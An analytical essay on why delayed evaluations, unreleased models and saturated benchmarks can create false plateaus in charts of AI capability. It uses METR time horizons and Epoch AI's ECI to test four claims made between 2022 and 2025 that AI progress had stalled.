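Outsiders rarely know how many finished models a developer is holding back or how good they are. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

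The assessment includes a chart of Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, on the company's own version of the ECI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in several ways, once with only the public models. Leaving out two of the unreleased models would hardly change the trend line, because they share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. Another unreleased model, called Model 4, scored so well that dprkay guessed it belonged to Anthropic's Mythos family. Leaving out a model like that would lower the end of the trend line.

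Missing models distort the apparent trend most when they are missing because they are strong. If a developer releases its small models immediately but spends six months safety-testing its largest, the best published scores can stay flat while its best models keep improving.

The same delay also conceals more ability when progress is faster. A three-month delay conceals 3.5 points of progress at a rate of 14 points a year, but 7 points at 28. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the gap between internal and public models could widen even if the delay stayed the same.

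### From release to an independent score

METR keeps a log of when it added each model to its time-horizon chart. Comparing it with Epoch AI's release dates shows how long one evaluator takes to test a model and publish the result. In 2025, METR added o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 within a day of their release, which is possible because it sometimes tests models before they are public. Several models from the following winter took much longer:

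| Model | Released | Added to METR's chart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 days |

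The longest of these delays, 77 days, is worth about 3 points at the ECI's recent pace.

According to METR, the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should take about a day. But staff first have to set up access, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They often have to restart runs, and reviewers then check for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

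Scores are also not always published in the order the models were released. METR published GPT-5.4's score before Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Google had released its model two weeks earlier. If an evaluator finishes testing the weaker of two new models first, the chart can seem to turn down until the other score is published.

Some models never receive a score. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because METR has limited capacity and prioritizes tests that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI. In August 2026, its page still listed GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, among models without a time horizon, and its log showed no new models since 8 May. GPT-5.5 scored 2.2 points higher on the ECI than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which METR had measured.

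### How old the models in academic papers are

Academic papers add a longer delay. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, studied 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. In about half, the title or abstract named a model whose age could be calculated. The average time between the newest named model's release and the paper's publication rose from about 4 months to 18.

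The delay grew by about 0.33 years per year. Plotting the models in these papers by publication date would therefore make them seem to improve at about two thirds of their true pace, so a gain of 14 points a year would look like 9.4.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the delay depends more on which model researchers choose than on how long they take. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. But 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, the models in trials were no older than those in other studies.

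This last result is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 22 trials and partly follows from the method. In their main analysis, Bin Tareaf and colleagues appear to have assumed that each study used a recent release of the model family it names, and a family that still receives updates always has a recent release. When they assumed the earliest release instead, the delay grew about twice as fast.

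In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the gap in ability instead of time. They identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. For 12,668 of them, they could place the best model tested on the ECI. In the median paper, that model was 10.5 points below the best one available when its researchers ran their tests.

This gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text said when the tests took place, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Compared with the best model available at publication, the gap for the whole set is 14.8 points, more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Some of this gap comes from researchers' choice of model rather than delay, because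 they often test a cheap model when a stronger one from the same family is already available.

The gap also widened by about 4 points a year. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose by about 9 points a year between March 2023 and October 2025, roughly when these tests took place. The models in the papers therefore improved at little more than half the frontier's pace, and anyone who judged AI progress by these papers would have seen a slowdown that had not happened.

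Readers can easily make this mistake, because about half of the abstracts include conclusions about AI in general. In early 2026, the best model in these papers was most often GPT-4o, released in May 2024. A paper may be correct that GPT-4o fails at diagnosis, but that is little evidence of whether AI stopped improving at diagnosis in 2025. Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than those with positive ones, so the problem isn't confined to sceptics.

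### From a saturated test to a harder one

METR noticed this delay before it became serious. In January 2026, it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR warned that the newest models still failed relatively few of the tasks, and it was already working on harder ones.

By February, the suite could barely separate the newest models. In March, Cotra of METR thought colleagues might struggle to build tasks that could measure models through the end of the year. Kinniment and colleagues published results on a longer set of tasks on 20 November, nine months after METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow nearly sixfold in nine months.

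Timing people on long tasks probably causes part of the delay. At METR's rates of pay, one attempt at a 30-hour task costs $1,500 to $3,000 before bonuses, and METR needs several skilled people to succeed at each task. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite.

Combining results from a new, harder test with those from the old one can create a false slowdown. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours in February, and the best models' was 27 hours in November. That increase implies a doubling time of 7.7 months, about half the pace that METR found. At METR's pace, a 27-hour horizon in November corresponds to about 5 hours in February, so either the February estimate was too high or the two sets of tasks are not comparable.

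The solution is to run older models on the new tasks, but this is often only partly possible. For the January suite, METR produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available and others needed a different scaffold. The new tasks also shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

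A gap between tests can also hide a real slowdown. If models had improved quickly until May and then stopped, accurate measurements in February and November would show only a moderate average pace. An evaluator would have to test the models released in between to find the slowdown.

### A false flat end, month by month

Suppose developers release a better model every two months and the frontier rises steadily by 14 points a year, starting from 100. Until month 8, an evaluator publishes each score on the day of release. After that, tests of new models take four months. An analyst looks for a plateau in month 12 and checks again in month 16:

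| Month | True frontier | Best score published so far | Scores by release date, seen in month 12 | Scores by release date, seen in month 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 107.0 | 107.0 | 107.0 | 107.0 |
| 8 | 109.3 | 109.3 | 109.3 | 109.3 |
| 10 | 111.7 | 109.3 | untested | 111.7 |
| 12 | 114.0 | 109.3 | untested | 114.0 |
| 14 | 116.3 | 111.7 | – | untested |
| 16 | 118.7 | 114.0 | – | untested |

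In month 12, the best published score has not changed for four months and is 4.7 points below the true frontier. Over the last six months, it has risen at an annual rate of 4.7 points, a third of the true pace, although the models' actual progress has not slowed.

Using publication dates makes this error permanent, because the late scores appear in months 14 and 16 and the flat stretch after month 8 stays on the chart. If the evaluator clears its backlog in month 16, the best score jumps from 111.7 to 118.7 in two months, three times the true gain. A real slowdown at that point could easily go unnoticed.

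Plotting each score at its model's release date fixes this, because the late scores fill in months 10 and 12. The analyst also has to end the line at the last tested model, because charting software often extends the best score so far to the present day, which would draw the same flat end from month 8 to month 12.

The analyst should also mark the two untested models, for instance with open circles along the bottom of the chart at their release dates, so that readers don't mistake missing scores for a lack of progress. The marks matter even more if the evaluator has tested some of the recent models but not the strongest. The analyst can't mark unreleased models, because outsiders don't know their dates, and should therefore note beside the chart that it covers only public models.

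Re-reading the chart in month 16 shows that the frontier kept rising through month 12. The analyst should download every score again rather than only adding new ones, because evaluators also correct old results. METR (2026) describes fixing a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. With a doubling time of four months, 20% equals about 1.3 months of progress. Adding new, corrected scores to the old, uncorrected ones would have made progress look slower than it was.

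If progress had really stopped after month 8, the chart in month 12 would have looked the same, so its flat end is not evidence for or against a plateau. The analyst has to wait until month 16 to learn how good the month-12 model was. Showing that the pace had only halved would take longer, because the four-month delay is added to the roughly 11 months needed to collect enough new records.

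## Applying the checks to four plateau claims, 2022 to 2025

Four times between 2022 and 2025, AI scores or press reports suggested that progress had slowed. Enough models have come out since to judge each claim on better evidence than anyone had at the time.

### Stanford's AI Index on 2022

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, part of an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), described the past year's improvement on many benchmarks as marginal. The best score on ImageNet rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, to 91.0%, although it had gained 27.7 points in a decade. In a commentary titled *Stanford's 2023 AI Index*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that all but seven of the benchmarks improved by less than 5% and asked whether AI had hit a "brick wall".

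Stanford HAI itself attributed the plateau to the tests. Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, explained in its *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that AI had reached 80 to 90% accuracy on most of them and had little room to improve.

ImageNet scores had almost stopped rising. The usual test set has 50,000 photographs, so the difference between two scores near 91% has a standard error of about 0.18 points, and the true gain was probably less than half a point. But some of the photographs have wrong or ambiguous labels, so the ceiling is somewhere below 100%. The flat scores therefore don't show whether image recognition had stopped improving.

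The 5% figure is a relative change, so it is hard to meet on tests where scores are already high. Going from 91.0% to a perfect score would be an improvement of only 9.9%. If the best score was already above 95.2%, no model could improve on it by 5%.

One of the year's apparently small gains also looks large when measured as a relative change. On VoxCeleb, which tests whether a program can recognise who is speaking, the best error rate fell from 0.42% to 0.14%, so the new system made a third as many errors as the old one. Gilbert + Tobin use this result to illustrate the lack of progress, because the drop was only 0.28 percentage points.

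The choice of benchmarks also affected how much progress was visible. HAI analysed about 50 benchmarks and published results for just over 20. It left some out because they showed so little progress, which made 2022 look better than the full set would have. But more than half of the published benchmarks involved images or video, while much of that year's progress was in language, so the selection could also have understated progress. Results for BEiT-3, a Microsoft model that handles both images and language, suggest how large this effect could be. It beat the previous best scores by 0.2 to 2.3% on four image tasks and by 1.6 to 6.4% on five tasks that combined images with language.

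MMLU was one of the few language tests in the report with plenty of room for improvement. The best score was 75.2%, up from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020. That figure was already out of date when HAI published the report, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, which scored 86.4%, three weeks earlier, on 14 March 2023.

The ECI, a composite measure, also shows progress in language models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends the index back to December 2021, when the best model was Google's GLaM, at 109.0. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. The estimates for these early models are very uncertain. If their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the 17-point rise from GLaM to GPT-4 runs from about 3 to 38 points. That interval is too wide to give a useful estimate of the pace, but it excludes a halt.

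Scores on harder tests soon rose quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* lists ImageNet among the saturated benchmarks that had prompted researchers to build harder ones. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives one-year gains of 48.9 points on GPQA and 18.8 points on MMMU, which tests reasoning about images and text.

So HAI described the scores correctly, but anyone who concluded that AI had stalled was wrong about language models. In image recognition, scores on Cityscapes, which tests whether a program can label every pixel of a street scene, had also levelled off, at about 86%. Without an estimate of that test's ceiling, a real slowdown in some kinds of computer vision remains possible.

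### From GPT-4 to GPT-4o

The evidence for a slowdown after GPT-4 is stronger because it comes from a composite of many tests. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2, and GPT-4o, which set a record in May 2024, scores 128.8. The frontier rose by 2.6 points in 14 months, or 2.2 points a year. Reasoning models later improved by 14 points a year.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the same period by who held the lead. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Changing the scale can't remove this difference in how long models led. But more competition could explain part of it, since the lead changes more often when more companies release strong models. Claude 3 Opus also led by only 0.3 points, so the timing of GPT-4's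 fall from first place may be due to chance.

The intervals are wide, running from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the gain between them is about −3 to 8 points, or −3 to 7 points a year. That range excludes a pace of 14 points a year but includes both a complete halt and the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models as a whole.

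The evidence was weaker still in the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI extended back to 2021. There, the corresponding interval for the gain runs from −10 to 14 points, which barely excludes a pace of 14 points a year.

The result also depends on starting from an unusually strong model. The Decoder calls GPT-4 an outlier at launch. It scored 3.2 points above Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, while GPT-4o scored 1.7 points below it. The line rose 7.5 points between the two releases, but the measured gain was about two thirds smaller because the period starts with a model above the line and ends with one below it. Starting from OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 121.9, gives a rise of 6.9 points in 11 months, or 7.5 points a year. The intervals for the two GPT-4 versions overlap, so the difference between their scores may be noise.

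METR's time horizons support the claim of a slowdown. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 8.5 minutes for the November version. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated both with more tasks and found them almost level, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The smaller set of tasks had made progress in 2023 look faster than it was.

GPT-4o's horizon on the larger set was about 6 minutes with the same testing software. METR lists the model as the November 2024 version, so the horizon had grown by only about 70% in the 20 months since GPT-4. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have grown more than sevenfold. These estimates are uncertain too, with intervals of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 to 12 for GPT-4o, but even growth from the bottom of GPT-4's interval to the top of GPT-4o's would only just reach sevenfold.

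Other developers were improving quickly while the frontier was nearly flat. Anthropic gained 7.0 points on the ECI in less than eight months, from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. Google gained 10.2 points in five months, from Gemini 1.0 Pro to the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of this improvement was catching up with OpenAI. In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small model that scored 126.9, about the same as the original GPT-4.

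The slow stretch ended during 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June, and o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, reached 136.6 in September. The frontier rose 7.8 points in the four months after GPT-4o, three times its gain over the previous 14 months. Reasoning was probably not the only cause, because the best score among non-reasoning models also rose 5.5 points between May and October, though that gain is only just statistically distinguishable from zero.

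The claim therefore partly holds. The frontier very probably moved more slowly than it did later, and neither saturation nor the choice of a single test explains this. Its pace is uncertain, and GPT-4's head start makes progress in the period look slower than it was. There was also no sign of a limit on AI, since models easily passed GPT-4o's level within months.

### Orion and the limits of pretraining

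In late 2024, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs had disappointed their developers. One of these runs produced OpenAI's Orion, which the company later released as GPT-4.5. The reports relied largely on people inside the companies, so outsiders had no published scores to check. Many readers took the reports to mean both that the return on pretraining had fallen and that AI progress was ending.

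To show that the return had fallen, someone would need an earlier return to compare it with. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 provides a rough one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 68 times as much. In the edition of the ECI that covers older models, InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, scores 104.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. The gain was

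(125.8 − 104.6) / log₁₀ 68 = 11.6 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The central estimate for the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was 7.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, about a third less than for the earlier step. But given the uncertainty in the scores alone, the earlier return could be from 4 to 26 points, and given the uncertainty in compute, the later one could be from 5 to 21. The earlier figure also includes almost three years of improvements in data, training methods and post-training, so it probably overstates what pretraining compute contributed. The estimates are consistent with a falling, steady or even rising return.

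Developers' choices provide indirect evidence about the returns to pretraining. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research judged that pretraining was delivering weaker returns than in the past. Greenblatt wrote that GPT-5 probably did not use a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected less from more pretraining than from more reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable inference about relative returns, but OpenAI would have made the same choice if pretraining had been as productive as ever and reinforcement learning had become a better use of the money.

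The claim about AI as a whole is much easier to judge. When the reports appeared, o1-mini had the highest ECI score of any released model, at 136.6. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December, within weeks of the reports. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's benchmark results were well beyond what people had anticipated, although the version released the following April fell short of the expectations raised by the demonstration. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025, 16.4 points above o1-mini. That is 14 points a year, more than twice the earlier pace of non-reasoning models.

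These gains may have been larger in mathematics and coding than elsewhere, but they are far too large for the claim that AI progress was ending to be true. The claim about pretraining may be right, and the reports deserve some weight because developers can compare their own models in ways outsiders can't. OpenAI hasn't published the matched scores that would settle it.

### GPT-5 as a stall

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and some people took it as a sign that AI had stalled. One of them, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, argued that events had disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, a reply to this argument, the only evidence offered so far was GPT-5.

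GPT-5 was a modest improvement over o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The ECI rose from 147.1 to 150.0. *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's original time horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At 80% success, the horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 25. But GPT-5 scored 23.8 ECI points higher than GPT-4, and its time horizon was about 26 times as long.

Most of the contrast disappears after allowing for the time between releases. The time horizons below come from METR's original set of tasks:

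| Compared with | Months before GPT-5 | ECI gain | ECI points per year | Growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 1.5-fold | 6.5 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 7.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 3.5-fold | 4.2 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 28.8 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 26-fold | 6.2 months |

The gain over GPT-4 was eight times the gain over o3, but it came over 29 months rather than four, so the average gain per month was almost the same. People who compared the two gains without dividing by time were mostly comparing lengths of time.

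The name GPT-5 encouraged people to compare the model with GPT-4. GPT-4 had scored 21 points more than InstructGPT, so anyone who expected a similar jump with each new number would have expected GPT-5 to gain about as much. It did, but OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, and o3 had already provided 88% of the gain. Wildeford's subtitle calls GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". People who had only used GPT-4o saw a jump of 21 points.

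GPT-5 also matched the existing trend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models gives 150.1 on GPT-5's release date, but Epoch AI fitted that line partly to GPT-5 and later models. A fairer test fits a straight line to only the five reasoning models that had set records before GPT-5. That line rises by 14.4 points a year and predicts 150.5 for 7 August, half a point more than GPT-5 scored. With so few models, the 90% prediction interval runs from about 146.5 to 154.5, so this is evidence against a large shortfall but not a small one.

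GPT-5's gain over o3 was below 14 points a year partly because o3 was itself 1.3 points above Epoch AI's line. The gain is also uncertain because o3's score is. GPT-5's score has no interval, since Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The interval for o3 puts the gain between 1.5 and 4.7 points, or 5 to 15 points a year. That range includes 14, so the comparison that made GPT-5 look weakest is too imprecise to show a slowdown.

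The time horizons are no more precise. When METR tested both models on its larger set of tasks in January 2026, o3's estimate rose from 94 minutes to 121 and GPT-5's from 138 to 214. The doubling time between them fell from about six and a half months to four and a half. METR later corrected its analysis, which changed recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by that much and left o3's unchanged, the doubling time would be 7.4 months. Progress between the same two models can therefore look faster or slower than usual, depending on the tasks and the analysis.

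Forecasts were a third kind of baseline, and GPT-5 fell short of the boldest ones. One forecast in the scenario *AI 2027* had time horizons growing at an accelerating rate. On the chart that tdko used, it reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. The scenario also forecast a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August, but the best score was about 75%. The SWE-bench miss is weaker evidence than it looks, because faulty tasks appear to cap SWE-bench Verified scores at about 84%.

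In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt treated these baselines separately. METR's time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically, so progress on this measure was around 50% faster than the historical rate. Greenblatt added that o3 might account for most of the difference as a one-off improvement, with progress since then closer to the historical average. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but none of this had produced a very large jump.

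Yet Greenblatt became less confident that AI would soon automate its own research. Greenblatt's estimated probability of full automation by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to 15%, and the probability by the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, and progress could be faster than the historical rate and still fall well short of that. Greenblatt also took the year's results as evidence that AI had not begun to level off soon after GPT-4.

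OpenAI may also have been capable of more than GPT-5 showed, because the model lacked some of the company's recent progress. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A comment on Redwood Research's blog quotes the company's announcement, which said that GPT-5 was coming soon but that OpenAI did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability "for many months".

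Later releases settle most of the argument. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 3.1 points in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat GPT-5 by 5.1 in December, a pace of nearly 15 points a year. After METR revised its estimates in January, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

Greenblatt had expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, or slightly more than quadruple each year. In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), so this forecast now looks too cautious. However, growth from GPT-5's revised 214 minutes to the 27 hours that METR measured in November implies a doubling time of about 160 days, which is close to the forecast, although that figure is unreliable because the tasks changed between the two measurements.

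The claim that GPT-5 showed a stall was wrong. Critics correctly noticed that its gain over o3 was small, but the two models were released only four months apart, and the gain was about what the average pace of progress since GPT-4 would have produced in that time. GPT-5's scores could not rule out a mild slowdown at the time, but models released in the following months showed no sign of one.

### The four verdicts

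| Claim | Decisive check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flat benchmark scores showed that AI stalled in 2022 | Whether the tests had room for gains and covered the abilities that were improving | False plateau for language models. A slowdown in some computer vision is possible. |
| The frontier barely moved from March 2023 to May 2024 | The interval for the gain on a composite measure, and the choice of GPT-4 as the starting point | Partly held. Progress was very probably slower than later, but its pace is uncertain, and it picked up within months. |
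| Disappointing pretraining runs in late 2024 showed that AI had hit a wall | Separating the return on pretraining from progress in released models | Wrong about AI progress. A fall in the return on pretraining is plausible but unproven. |
| GPT-5 showed that AI had stalled in August 2025 | Dividing each gain by the time since the earlier model | Wrong. The step from o3 was small because little time had passed, though one release could not rule out a mild slowdown. |
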